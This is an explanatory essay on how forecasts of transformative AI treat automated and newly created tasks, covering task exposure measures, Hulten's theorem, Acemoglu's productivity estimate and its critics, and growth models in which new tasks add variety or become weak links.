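# New tasks and automated tasks in forecasts of transformative AI

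## Automated tasks, new tasks and what counts as transformative

Transformative AI is a loose term for artificial intelligence that changes the economy about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. People who forecast its arrival often start from a fixed list of the tasks that workers do in some base year. They estimate what fraction of the list AI can do, project how fast that fraction will rise, and work out the effects on output, wages and jobs. This method leaves open whether the economy would be fully automated if AI could do every task on a list made in 2020.

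Automating every task on a list from 2020 would automate the economy of 2020, but technology also creates new work that the list leaves out. Brynjolfsson (2022) illustrates this in *The Turing Trap* with a thought experiment. Daedalus, the craftsman of Greek legend, builds machines that do every job his fellow Greeks did 3,500 years ago, including herding sheep, making pots, weaving tunics, mending carts and bleeding the sick. Labour productivity soars and the Greeks live at leisure, but their health and living standards remain far below today's because goods like clay pots provide only so much value, even when they are free. Brynjolfsson argues that most of the value economies have added since then came from goods and services that ancient kings did not have.

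The story leaves out the possibility that machines could do the later work too. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) accept that anyone who extrapolates from O*NET, the US government's catalogue of occupations and their tasks, may predict transformative AI much too early, because new and often more complex tasks keep appearing. But they add that people have a finite set of mental and physical capabilities, and machines that matched all of them could do any new task that a person could. Some new work may also be less new than it looks, since most office professions could count as specialised descendants of the scribe or the philosopher.

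So it matters a lot how AI comes to do the tasks on the list. A system that reviews contracts well because it has learned from millions of reviewed contracts may be little help with a job that someone invents next year, while one that picks up unfamiliar jobs as fast as a capable graduate can learn the new job too.

### Terms

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a task, which is a type of work such as reviewing a contract, from an instance, which is a single performance of that task. The difference matters because AI may review some contracts while lawyers review the rest. An occupation is a bundle of tasks. By Brynjolfsson's count, O*NET lists 27 tasks for a radiologist, including reading mammograms and comforting worried patients.

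Automation, or task substitution, moves a task from people to machines or software, as when a camera that reads number plates replaces a toll booth attendant. Augmentation keeps the person and helps them get more done, as when a labourer shifts more earth with a bulldozer than with a shovel. Both can save the same amount of money, but different people receive the income. In the model that Korinek and colleagues use, all the wages once paid for an automated task go to the owners of capital, however small the saving that prompted the switch.

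Task creation is the appearance of work that nobody did before, whether people or machines do it. Building websites is an example, since nobody did it for a living in 1980.

The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers. If a bakery has $100 left after paying for flour and power, and $60 of that goes to the bakers, its labour share is 60%. Korinek and colleagues start from a labour share of 60% for the US economy. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of labour and capital combined. It rises when the same bakers with the same ovens make more bread, for example by following a better schedule.

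The elasticity of substitution (σ) measures how easily more of one good makes up for less of another. If the price of one good falls by 1% relative to another's, buyers raise their relative purchases of it by σ percent. Trammell and Korinek (2020), in an earlier guide also titled *Economic growth under transformative AI*, give left and right shoes as the extreme case, where σ is zero because a second left shoe is useless without a second right one. When σ is below 1, the goods are complements, and the one that becomes plentiful takes a smaller share of spending.

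Korinek and colleagues set σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.5, though they note that estimates range from below one to above one. At 0.5, if AI made contract review nearly free, the economy would spend a smaller share of its income on it and a larger share on tasks that still need people. Such a task is called a weak link if it limits total output because other tasks cannot make up for it. Because spending shares shift as automation proceeds, the economic weights on a 2020 task list go out of date even if no new tasks appear.

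### Three outcomes and their dates

"Transformative AI" can mean at least three things, so a forecaster who predicts a year for it needs to say which one they mean.

In one sense of the term, AI is transformative when it can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, asked the contributors to their volume to assume something of this kind. They borrowed the phrase "country of geniuses in a data center" from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. This would consist of millions of systems at or above the level of the brightest people in virtually every cognitive field, each working 10 to 100 times faster. The definition doesn't require that businesses have put these systems to work.

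A second meaning of "transformative" is that output growth rises several-fold. Trammell and Korinek call AI transformative when it makes capital a close enough substitute for labour to drive growth on its own. Today, a shortage of workers limits what extra machines can add. Once machines can build and run more machines, that limit disappears, and growth accelerates sharply in nearly all the models they review.

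The third meaning is a collapse of the labour share. In Trammell and Korinek's main case, this accompanies the jump in growth. They describe an exception in which machines can make more machines without human help, but consumer goods still need people and σ in making those goods is exactly 1. Consumption can then grow fast while the labour share stays constant. They put this case aside because it depends on that exact value. Agrawal and colleagues summarise a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo in which the labour share approaches zero even though people keep some economic role. A low share also doesn't have to mean low pay. If output tripled while the labour share halved, total pay would rise by half.

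Two recent works differ on whether AI would reach the capability milestone before or after the growth milestone. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed 69 economists between October 2025 and February 2026. On average, the economists gave a 14% chance to a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Assuming that scenario, the median economist expected GDP growth of only 3.5% a year in the late 2040s, and the median AI expert expected 5.3%. If the economists are right, AI could reach the capability milestone in 2030 and growth might still not have multiplied by 2050. Respondents disagreed more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive.

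Korinek and colleagues describe a quite different, extreme scenario for 2030. AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work, GDP grows by 15% a year against 2% without AI, and labour's share of income has dropped from 60% to 45%. Growth is more than seven times as high, even though people still do over half of that cognitive work. They attach no probability to the scenario. The figure for cognitive work covers only what AI actually performs, so AI might by then be able to do a good deal more.

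New tasks can move these dates by different amounts and in different directions. A capability date based on a 2020 list of tasks does not move. A date based on all work being done at the time moves later for as long as the new tasks need people. The collapse of the labour share also moves later if people are paid to do the new tasks, but could come sooner if machines do them from the start. The effect on growth is unclear even when people do the new work, because a product that people want adds output, but a task that only people can do may become another weak link.

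### A count with 100 tasks

An invented example illustrates the dependence on who does the new work. Suppose the base-year list has 100 tasks of equal value, all initially done by people. AI then takes over 60 of them, so it covers 60% of the list. Over the same period, 20 new tasks appear, bringing the economy's total to 120.

| Who does the 20 new tasks | Tasks AI does | Coverage of all 120 | Human share (h) | Reinstatement ratio (R) |
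|---|---|---|---|---|
| People do all 20 | 60 | 50% | 50% | 0.33 |
| AI does 12, people 8 | 72 | 60% | 40% | 0.13 |
| AI does 15, people 5 | 75 | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0.08 |

The human share, h, is the fraction of all current tasks, old and new, that only people can do. The reinstatement ratio, R, is the number of new tasks for people divided by the number of tasks automated over the same period. At R = 1, people would gain one task for every task they lost. Here they lose 60 and gain at most 20.

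AI's coverage falls to 50% if people do all 20 new tasks and rises to 62.5% if AI does 15 of them. It stays at 60% if AI does 12, because AI already did 60% of the old tasks. New tasks therefore lower AI's coverage only when AI does a smaller fraction of them than of the old ones.

Coverage also depends on how the tasks are weighted. If each new task were worth twice as much as an old one, coverage by value would be about 43% with people doing all the new tasks, and about 64% with AI doing 15 of the 20.

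*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to take the bottom row seriously. It models an economy in which AI learns a task from data that people generate by doing it, and data from one task helps with similar ones. If new tasks appear slowly, AI can take them over soon after they emerge because the data from existing work is enough. People may keep a temporary advantage in new tasks if they appear quickly. The result does not show how quickly new tasks appear in the real economy.

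### Two possible errors

A forecast based on a fixed task list can overstate automation because it leaves out new tasks. In the top row of the table, a forecaster who looks only at the old list reports 60% automation when AI covers half of current work. The effect on dates can be larger. Suppose people have 40 old tasks left and AI takes over ten tasks a year. On the fixed list, full automation is four years away. If people also gain five new tasks each year, their total falls by only five a year and the wait doubles to eight years. If they gain ten new tasks a year, full automation never arrives while both rates hold.

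A forecast that overstates automation can also underestimate output, because adding up the savings on old tasks leaves out what new products and activities contribute. Brynjolfsson gives bookselling as an example. Robot cashiers in existing bookshops would have cut costs a little. Amazon instead changed how people find and buy books, with a far larger selection, customer reviews, and home delivery of orders placed at any hour. A forecaster could have correctly estimated the wages robots would save on every bookshop task and still missed most of the gain.

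It is less clear whether the missing benefit would show up as faster GDP growth. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, points out that statisticians compute real growth by averaging the growth rates of individual goods, weighted by what people spend on each. In his example, an economy produces only food, and output grows by 5% a year. Then someone invents the string quartet, and performances grow by 1% a year. By the time half of all spending goes to quartets, measured growth has fallen to 3%, and it approaches 1% as their share rises further. Yet people have as much food as they would have had without quartets, and they have music too.

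Trammell grants that some new goods, such as semiconductors, grow faster than old ones. But new activities could still cause forecasts to underestimate living standards and overestimate GDP growth, which is a problem for anyone who defines transformative AI by GDP.

Which error is larger depends on how much new work appears, who does it and what it adds to output. Three kinds of research bear on this. Task-based growth models, such as Korinek and colleagues', treat output as the joint product of many tasks and calculate what changes as machines take over some of them. Takeoff models driven by computing power, such as the one Davidson published with Open Philanthropy in 2023, project how quickly growing computing power and better algorithms will enable AI to do the remaining cognitive tasks. Historical research on new occupations measures how much new work earlier technologies brought and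 who did it. *New Frontiers*, by Autor, Chin and colleagues, for example, links eight decades of job titles to US census data.

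## Counting the tasks AI can do and turning the count into output

Counting automatable tasks requires a list of tasks and a rule for deciding which ones AI can do. The usual list is O*NET, which covers around 800 US occupations. The most widely used ratings come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). People and the AI model GPT-4 judged whether a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, could at least halve the time each task takes without reducing quality.

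Eloundou and colleagues estimated that an LLM alone could significantly speed up about 15% of US workers' tasks. With extra software built on the LLM, the share rose to between 47% and 56%. Much of that software did not exist yet. *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2025) notes that the instructions for rating tasks with this software gave examples such as a program that summarises past cases in an area of law and writes research memos for a law firm. So the higher figure is partly a guess about what developers would build. A high rating also doesn't mean that AI could do the task without a person. For example, AI might halve the time a doctor spends writing up notes, but the doctor would still have to work on them.

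### Feasible tasks and tasks in use

In *Labor market impacts of AI*, Anthropic's Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) combined these ratings with records of how people use Claude into a measure they call observed exposure. A feasible task counts as covered if it appears often enough in work-related use. It gets full weight if Claude does the task itself and half weight if Claude only assists. For each occupation, they then average these weights across its tasks, in proportion to the time workers spend on each.

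Coverage was far below what the raters judged feasible. In computer and mathematical occupations, they rated 94% of tasks as feasible for an LLM, but Claude covered 33%. Computer programmers had the highest coverage, at 75%, while 30% of US workers, including cooks, lifeguards and bartenders, had none. Some of the gap has little to do with what AI can do, because legal limits and the need for a person to check the result can slow adoption. For example, the raters scored authorising drug refills as fully feasible, and Massenkoff and McCrory agree, but they had not seen Claude do it.

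Korinek and colleagues put observed exposure at about 14% of task time, averaged over all US occupations. This is more than the share of work done with AI, because a task counts in full once AI is used for it often enough. If lawyers use Claude often enough for some contract reviews, all contract review counts, including the reviews that lawyers still do alone. Korinek and colleagues therefore multiply the 14% by the share of instances that people or firms do with AI. They put that share at 10% for mid-2026, which is a judgement rather than a measurement. In late 2025, 18% of US firms used AI, and those firms accounted for 32% of employment, but a firm that uses AI usually does so on a few tasks and only some of the time. Multiplying 14% by 10% gives 1.4% of all task instances.

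Cost explains another part of the gap. *AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024) cites work by Svanberg and colleagues on computer vision, software that interprets images. At the prices of the time, US firms would have gained from adopting AI in only 23% of the vision tasks it could do. Within ten years, about half of the tasks would become worth automating if costs fell by 22% a year, and about 80% if they fell by 50% a year.

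Each of these counts is defensible, but a forecast that mixes them can show growth that nobody has observed. Korinek and colleagues start from the 14% for observed use in 2026, then assume that AI will affect 20% to 50% of tasks in 2030, a range they take from the feasibility ratings. Some of the rise could therefore come from switching measures. This is not a mistake, since they present the 2030 figures as assumptions, but it makes the rise from 2026 to 2030 weak evidence about how fast AI will advance.

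The counts are not forecasts of job losses either. Massenkoff and McCrory recall an earlier attempt that classed about a quarter of US jobs as vulnerable to moving overseas. A decade later, most of those jobs still had healthy employment growth. Observed exposure is slightly correlated with official projections. For every 10 percentage points of extra coverage, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 0.6 points less employment growth in an occupation between 2024 and 2034. The feasibility ratings alone show no such relationship. But the official projections are themselves forecasts, so their agreement with observed exposure is limited support for either.

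### How the list goes out of date

The feasibility ratings refer to LLMs of early 2023, so some tasks that scored zero then may be feasible now. Researchers can fix this by rating the same tasks again, but a list that omits tasks is harder to fix. Massenkoff and McCrory found that 97% of observed Claude use fell on tasks that the 2023 ratings had marked as feasible. This supports the ratings but is a weak test of whether the list is complete, because the researchers sort use by O*NET task. They either assign an activity missing from O*NET to the nearest existing task or leave it out.

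One remedy is to define tasks so broadly that they never go out of date. Jones and Tonetti (2026) do this in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, which models US growth. They treat tilling soil by hand, with an ox and plough, and with a satellite-guided tractor as different procedures for the same task. They acknowledge that some tasks, such as repairing a computer, did not always exist, but they keep the set of tasks fixed, partly because this keeps the model simple. The broad definition is a problem for forecasting jobs, though, because it doesn't distinguish a new procedure that needs many people from one that needs none.

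### From the count to output

Economists usually convert a count of tasks into a productivity gain with Hulten's theorem, a 1978 result by Charles Hulten. In an efficient economy, making a task slightly cheaper raises total productivity by the percentage fall in its cost multiplied by its share of GDP. If contract review accounts for 1% of GDP and becomes 10% cheaper, productivity rises by about 0.1%.

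The reasoning starts from the cost of making one unit of the economy's output, with wages and the price of capital held fixed. Suppose that each unit of output requires a certain quantity of task i. If the task gets slightly cheaper, the cost of a unit of output falls by that quantity times the drop in the task's cost. Firms will also rearrange their production to use more of the cheaper task. But they were already using the cheapest mix they could find, so a small rearrangement saves almost nothing extra. Dividing through by total cost gives:

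proportional fall in the cost of output ≈ sum over all tasks of (task's share of total cost × proportional fall in the task's cost)

When the same output costs 1% less to make, the same workers and machines can make about 1% more. The sum is therefore also the rise in TFP.

What remains is to find the cost shares. Labour tasks together account for the labour share of GDP. AI affects only some of them, and firms use it for only some instances of those. If the saving is the same wherever AI is in use, the sum becomes a product of four numbers:

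productivity gain ≈ labour share × share of tasks affected × share of instances done with AI × saving per instance

The middle scenario for 2030 from Korinek and colleagues supplies an example. In an economy with $100 of output, labour earns $60. AI affects 30% of labour tasks by value, or $18 worth, and firms use it on 40% of the instances, which is $7.20 worth. Each of those instances becomes cheaper by 0.45 log points, so the saving is about 0.45 × $7.20, or $3.24. In the form of the equation:

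0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032

TFP is therefore about 3% higher than it would be without AI. Log points are close to percentages for small changes, but a fall of 0.45 log points in a task's cost is a larger change, equal to a 36% cut.

The formula gives the same productivity gain whether AI replaces a lawyer or helps the lawyer work faster, as long as the saving is the same. It also has no term for the reinstatement ratio, so a forecaster can run the calculation without estimating how many new tasks will appear.

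A TFP gain also differs from a GDP gain. In this scenario GDP ends up 8.3% above its path without AI, compared with 3% for TFP, mainly because firms respond by building 13.8% more capital. Published forecasts are easy to compare incorrectly because some report TFP, some output per worker and some GDP.

The same formula puts the total gain from AI so far at roughly 0.25% to 0.4%, using the mid-2026 inputs of 14% and 10% and the starting savings of 0.30 to 0.45 log points that Korinek and colleagues use. An effect that small would be hard to detect in national productivity statistics.

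### Acemoglu's estimate and the replies

In the best-known use of this method, *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu (2025) concluded that AI's effect over ten years would be modest. The paper first circulated in April 2024, and Aghion and Bunel set out the inputs to that version. Tasks exposed to AI make up 19.9% of GDP, based on the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues. Firms find it profitable to use AI in 23% of those tasks, the share from the computer vision study. The saving in labour costs is 27%, the average of a 40% gain for analysts and a 14% gain for customer service workers in two trials. The labour share in the exposed tasks is 57%.

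Multiplying these gives 0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 0.007, or a TFP gain of 0.7% over the decade and 0.07 percentage points a year. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts his estimate at about 0.06 points. Bontadini and colleagues quote a figure of 0.12 points for his paper, but that is for output per worker. Dividing 0.07 by the labour share, which allows for capital growing along with productivity, gives about the same figure.

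Acemoglu thinks even 0.07 may be too high. According to the abstract of the 2024 draft, which the blog Marginal Revolution (2024) reproduced, the early trials covered tasks that are easy to learn and have clear measures of success. Later gains would have to come from harder tasks, where the right decision depends on context and an AI system has no objective result to learn from. If savings are smaller on those tasks, a 27% average overstates the gain.

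Aghion and Bunel kept Acemoglu's formula and changed three of his four inputs. The table sets both calculations beside the 2030 example.

| Estimate | Tasks exposed or affected | Share of those done with AI | Saving | Labour share | TFP gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 version | 0.199 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.7% over ten years |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 6.8% over ten years |
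| Korinek and colleagues, middle scenario | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 3.2% by 2030 |

Aghion and Bunel estimate 0.68 points a year, almost ten times Acemoglu's figure. Their estimate is higher because they use three times his value for exposure, 2.2 times his value for the share of tasks in which AI pays for itself, and 1.5 times his value for the cost saving. With the lowest and highest values they found in the literature, their estimate ranges from 0.07 to 1.24 points, which puts Acemoglu's at the bottom of the range.

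Aghion and Bunel's case is strongest on cost. Keeping the profitable share at 23% for ten years means assuming that AI will not get cheaper to use, which is hard to defend. Raising only that input to 50% would lift Acemoglu's estimate to about 0.15 points a year. Their exposure figure is more doubtful. It comes from a study that rated the abilities each job needs rather than its tasks, and that reported a share of work rather than a share of GDP. They assume the two shares are similar. They also treat a 40% rise in productivity as a 40% cut in labour costs, but producing 40% more per hour cuts the labour cost of each unit by only 29%.

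Other economists' estimates fall between the two. Bontadini and colleagues summarise an OECD calculation from 2024 as roughly 30% of tasks exposed, 20% of those automated and a 30% saving, which works out at 0.18 points a year. *Miracle or Myth?*, a later paper by the OECD's Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2025), also builds on Acemoglu's method and estimates 0.3 to 0.9 points of TFP growth a year.

Estimates from records of AI use are higher again. *AI Economics* (2026), a blog post comparing the methods, reports that Anthropic's usage data imply 0.7 to 1.8 points of productivity growth a year. Much of the difference comes from the size of the time saving per task. Conversations with Claude suggest an average gain of 1.6 log points (finishing a task about five times as fast). Korinek and colleagues start from about a quarter of that gain, in line with field trials and with results at firms that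 use AI heavily. The lower figure seems safer for a whole economy because people tend to bring Claude the tasks it does well, and they may spend time checking its work that the conversations don't record.

Evidence from 2026 makes Acemoglu's estimate look low, at least on adoption. His inputs imply that firms will use AI for 4.6% of tasks after a decade (0.199 × 0.23). By the rough figure above, AI was already used for 1.4% of task instances in mid-2026, and two more doublings would take it past 4.6%. In the most modest of Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios, AI reaches 4% of task instances at the start of 2030 and TFP is 0.7% higher, which is the same total gain as Acemoglu's in a little over half the time.

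### When savings are large

Hulten's theorem is exact only for very small changes, because a task's share of spending shifts as its cost falls. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is below 1, that share shrinks, so each further saving applies to a smaller part of the economy and the simple sum is too high.

The size of the error is easy to work out for σ = 0.5, the value that Korinek and colleagues use. At that value, the cost of a unit of output is the square of a weighted average of the square roots of the task costs. Let x be the part of total spending on which firms use AI, and a the saving in log points. With wages and the price of capital unchanged, the gain is:

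−2 × ln(1 − x + x × e^(−a/2))

In the 2030 example, x is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40, or 0.072. The table holds x at that value and increases the saving.

| Cut in the cost of each instance | Saving (log points) | Productivity gain from the simple sum | Gain with σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | 0.45 | 0.032 | 0.029 |
| 55% | 0.80 | 0.058 | 0.048 |
| 80% | 1.6 | 0.115 | 0.081 |
| 100% (free) | no limit | no limit | 0.149 |

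The top row reproduces the exact solution of 0.029 that Korinek and colleagues report, so the error hardly matters for their middle scenario. With the fivefold speed-up from the Claude conversations, the simple sum is too high by more than 40%. If AI made the same work free, the sum would have no upper limit, yet productivity would rise by only about 16%, because the economy would still have to pay for all the other tasks, which are the weak links. If σ were exactly 1, spending shares would not change and the simple sum would be right for a speed-up of any size. If σ were above 1, the sum would be too low.

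The saving from automating a task also depends on how long ago the firm automated it. Jones and Tonetti point out that when automation happens gradually, a firm moves a task from workers to machines when the two cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes in later years, because machines improve at the task faster than workers do. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the productivity of machines at a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of workers. At that rate, ten years after the switch, a machine would do the task for about 26% less than a worker would.

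A forecaster who measures the saving in a short trial and holds it fixed for a decade misses this later growth. Acemoglu's average includes a 14% gain for customer service workers, which is itself an average over the whole trial. Aghion and Bunel note that the gain had settled at about 25% after three months. In their middle scenario, Korinek and colleagues let the saving grow by 0.028 log points a year, close to the historical rate that Jones and Tonetti found for machines.

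The share of tasks that are automated also has to keep rising. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, the US private business sector would have lost 87% of its TFP growth up to 2023, even with machines improving as fast as they did. The number is rough because they used ChatGPT's Deep Research to estimate when each task was automated. But it suggests that a forecast is more sensitive to how the number of tasks AI can do grows than to how much AI improves at the tasks it can already do.

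### New goods and activities

A product that doesn't exist in the base year has no share of spending, so its weight in the sum is zero, however valuable it later becomes. The theorem also applies only to small changes in cost, and the arrival of a new product isn't one, because the product was previously unavailable at any price.

The omission makes the estimate too low when people value the new activity more than what they give up for it. Suppose AI makes possible a new medical test that costs $50, and patients would pay up to $70 for it. Each test leaves someone $20 better off, but the cost-saving sum includes none of that gain. Measured GDP may not include much of it either, as Trammell's example of the string quartet showed.

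Some new tasks instead reduce the gains from AI, because they are extra work created by using it. A lawyer who saves 30 minutes on a contract but spends ten minutes checking the AI's work has saved only 20. If the trial measured the net saving of 20 minutes, the estimate already accounts for the checking, and a forecaster who adds it again as new output would count it twice. If the trial measured only the 30 minutes, the estimate is too high.

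A comparison with earlier technologies avoids the zero weight, since past growth includes the effect of new products. Aghion and Bunel also use this approach, and estimate that AI will add 1.3 points a year to productivity growth if it does as much as electricity did in Europe in the 1920s, or 0.8 points if it matches digital technology in the United States around 2000. Both figures are above the 0.68 points from their task formula. But the difference doesn't measure the effect of new goods, because the historical figures are for output per worker and so include the effect of extra capital. The comparison also assumes that AI will resemble one of those two technologies.

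Aghion and Bunel's estimate also leaves out AI's effect on research. They say the estimate may be a lower bound because AI may speed up the production of ideas, which could raise growth permanently rather than for a decade. They are cautious about how soon this might happen, because an AI system can propose millions of new materials but someone still has to make and test them.

Two estimates of this channel's effect differ widely. Bontadini and colleagues treat AI as a better way of producing software, research, designs and other knowledge that businesses invest in. Such investment is already about 10% to 15% of GDP, whereas steam engines took about a century to reach 4%. They conclude that AI could raise annual growth in output per worker by up to one percentage point in the United States and about 0.3 points in Europe. Korinek and colleagues find that faster research adds well under 1%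 to labour productivity in total by 2030, even in their extreme scenario. In their model, physical tasks still slow research, and new ideas take decades to have their full effect.

The one-point figure from Bontadini and colleagues includes the software that firms buy to use AI, and the higher feasibility ratings also depend on some of that software. Adding the figure to a task-based estimate would therefore count part of the gain twice.

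Acemoglu's main estimate covers automation and the help AI gives workers in their existing tasks, but leaves out new tasks. An MIT article, *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, quotes him asking, "Where will the new tasks for humans with generative AI come from?" He answers that nobody knows yet. It is reasonable not to estimate the effect of new tasks for that reason, but the lack of an estimate isn't evidence that the effect is zero.

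He also warns that some of the new tasks may do harm, such as designing algorithms that manipulate people online. GDP includes this work at whatever price someone pays for it. If a company pays for manipulative advertising and its customers then pay for software to block it, both payments count as output, although nobody is better off. Allowing for new tasks could therefore raise a GDP forecast even if those tasks add little to living standards or lower them.

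## How a new task changes output in a model

To include new tasks, a forecaster has to decide how they enter the equation for output. *Tasks At Work* (2025), a review of task-based models, lists the creation of new tasks as a kind of technological change separate from automation and from making workers or capital more productive. Economists model new tasks differently, and the choice of method can determine whether a new task raises or lowers output.

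In some models a new task replaces an old one. In others it adds to the variety of things the economy can make, or becomes another essential step in production. Jones and Tonetti keep the list of tasks fixed and add only new ways of doing those tasks.

To compare these treatments, suppose an economy has 110 workers, no machines and ten tasks, with 11 workers on each task. Workers are equally productive at every task, except where noted in the table. The arithmetic is illustrative and does not come from any of the works cited.

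| What arrives | Change in output at σ = 2 | Change in output at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| An eleventh task | +10% | −17% |
| An eleventh task, with the task weights rescaled to sum to one | 0% | 0% |
| A new task that replaces the oldest, where people are 2% more productive at each newer task | +2% | +2% |
| A new procedure that doubles productivity at one of the ten tasks | +10% | +6% |

### The eleventh task

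If y is the amount of work done on each task, and every task has equal weight, the usual equation is:

output = (sum over all tasks of y^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

At σ = 2, output is the square of the sum of the square roots of the number of workers on each task. Ten tasks with 11 workers each give (10 × √11)², or 1,100. Eleven tasks with ten workers each give (11 × √10)², or 1,210, which is 10% more. At σ = 0.5, output is one divided by the sum of the reciprocals of those numbers of workers. Ten tasks give 11/10, or 1.1, and eleven tasks give 10/11, or about 0.91, which is 17% less. The units are arbitrary, so only the percentage changes matter.

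The general result follows from spreading L workers evenly over N tasks, so that y is L/N. The sum is then N × (L/N)^((σ − 1)/σ), and raising it to the power σ/(σ − 1) gives:

output = L × N^(1/(σ − 1))

More tasks raise output when σ is above 1, because the exponent is then positive, and lower output when σ is below 1, because the exponent is then negative.

Firms can ignore a task only when σ is above 1. At σ = 2, a task that nobody does adds nothing to the sum, so output doesn't fall if firms leave it undone. They take up a new task because the first worker on it adds more than the eleventh worker on an old one. At σ = 0.5, output depends on a sum of reciprocals, which grows without limit as the work done on any task approaches zero. Output then falls to zero, so firms have to move people from other work to the new task.

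### New tasks as variety

The best-known growth model with σ above 1 is Paul Romer's. In *Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer, 1989), growth comes from research, and the stock of human capital determines how fast the economy grows. A large population is not enough by itself. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (Tritsaris, 2025) presents a simple version in which researchers invent designs for new inputs, and existing designs make it easier to invent more. Output follows the equation above, except that the power on each input must lie between 0 and 1. That restriction keeps σ above 1, so the benefit of variety is an assumption of the model.

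Trammell and Korinek, in the 2025 revision of their guide, point out that in this kind of model each old task's share of spending falls towards zero as new tasks appear, while the amount spent on it stays constant. In the example with σ = 2, the eleventh task reduces each old task's share from 10% to about 9.1%, but total spending rises from 1,100 to 1,210, so spending on each old task stays at 110. Trammell and Korinek add that this amount need not stay exactly constant. Horses do a smaller share of the economy's tasks than they did before motor vehicles, yet total real spending on them has risen and fallen without approaching zero.

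In the earlier version of the guide, Trammell and Korinek combine automation and task creation in one equation. Workers' contribution to output is the number of workers multiplied by (number of tasks that people do)^(1/(σ − 1)), which reduces to the formula above if no tasks are automated. At σ = 2, 3% annual growth in the number of tasks that people do has the same effect as a 3% annual rise in every worker's productivity. At σ = 3, the equivalent rise is 1.5%, because variety adds less to output when tasks are closer substitutes.

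New tasks can also be automated later. With σ above 1, automating more kinds of task has the same effect as adding machines. Trammell and Korinek consider a case where the total number of tasks grows at a steady rate but the number that people do stays fixed. Output growth then rises without limit and the labour share falls to zero, although wages also grow faster and faster. If machines instead do a constant fraction of all tasks, the outcome is similar but better for workers. If a fixed resource such as land were a complement to everything else, output would instead approach a ceiling and wages would fall to zero.

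Tritsaris makes the number of tasks a result of research, and gives prompt engineering and the production of synthetic data as examples of tasks that AI has already created. In the model, new tasks appear faster when there are more researchers, when AI is better at helping them and when more tasks already exist. Automation also improves the AI, for example because industrial robots send back training data. More automation therefore leads to more new tasks, which leave more to automate. People have their greatest advantage over machines in new tasks, so they do them at first but may lose them to machines later.

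Tritsaris states that output rises with the number of tasks, as long as each added task produces something. In the model's equation, this is true only when σ is above 1. The baseline value is 2, but the simulations also try values down to 0.8, where an extra task would lower output. In the main simulation, output falls when the number of tasks grows while capital and labour stay fixed, and the labour share rises slightly. Tritsaris attributes the loss partly to the extra tasks and partly to the cost of being locked into automated systems. But at σ = 2 the equation implies that extra tasks alone would raise output, so the lock-in cost and the model's other costs are the likelier cause. The rate of task creation is assumed, so the simulation can show how the mechanisms interact but can't predict how many tasks research will create.

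### New tasks as weak links

Jones and Tonetti give the opposite case. They set σ below 1 and write that adding new tasks in such an economy "could easily reduce output", since each new task is another possible weak link. Trammell and Korinek reach the same conclusion from their equation. When σ is below 1, creating a new task that only people can do spreads labour more thinly and is never productive.

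In a weak-link economy, new tasks can reduce output by a very large amount, and the loss is larger when people do more of them. In the earlier count of 100 tasks, AI took over 60 and 20 new ones appeared. If people do all 20, the number of tasks that people do rises from 40 to 60. In Trammell and Korinek's equation with σ = 0.5, each worker then contributes (40/60)², or 44%, of what they would have contributed without the new tasks. If AI does 15 of the 20, people do 45 tasks and the figure is (40/45)², or 79%. When machines are so plentiful that only labour limits output, total output also falls to 44% or 79% of what it would have been.

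Even if people are very good at the new task, the loss doesn't become a gain, because at best the task takes up almost no labour. If the 110 workers are 100 times as productive at the eleventh task as at the others, and move to wherever they add most, output still falls by 2% at σ = 0.5.

One good reason not to use these figures in a forecast is that they change sharply when σ is near 1. Going from 10 tasks to 11 lowers output by 61% at σ = 0.9 and raises it by 159% at σ = 1.1. Since published estimates of σ fall on both sides of 1, a forecaster can learn almost nothing from this version of the equation about the size or direction of the effect.

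A more basic problem is that the calculated output depends on how someone divides work into tasks. Suppose a statistician splits contract review into finding risky clauses and suggesting changes to them. Lawyers still do the same work, but the model now has one more task, so the equation gives a different output.

Rescaling the weights removes this problem. The modeller gives each of N equal tasks a weight of 1/N and multiplies its term in the sum by that weight raised to the power 1/σ. This multiplies output by N^(−1/(σ − 1)), which cancels the effect of the number of tasks and leaves output equal to L. In effect, each unit of output needs slightly less of every old task when a new task is added. If the modeller instead multiplies each term by 1/N, without the power, output is L/N and falls by 9% when the number of tasks rises from 10 to 11, whatever the value of σ.

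With rescaled weights, a new task changes output only if people or machines are more or less productive at it than at the old tasks. Rescaling is a sensible default for a forecaster who has a count of new tasks but no evidence on what they add. It rules out any benefit from variety, so a forecaster who believes that new products make people better off has to add that benefit separately.

### Replacing old tasks

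Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo avoided the problem in a 2018 model by keeping the number of tasks constant. Trammell and Korinek describe a simplified version in which the tasks form a range of fixed length. New tasks enter at one end, and at first only people can do them. Machines gradually take over the older tasks, and the oldest, which machines already do, leave at the other end. Retyping a whole page to correct one word, for example, was ordinary office work until word processors made it unnecessary.

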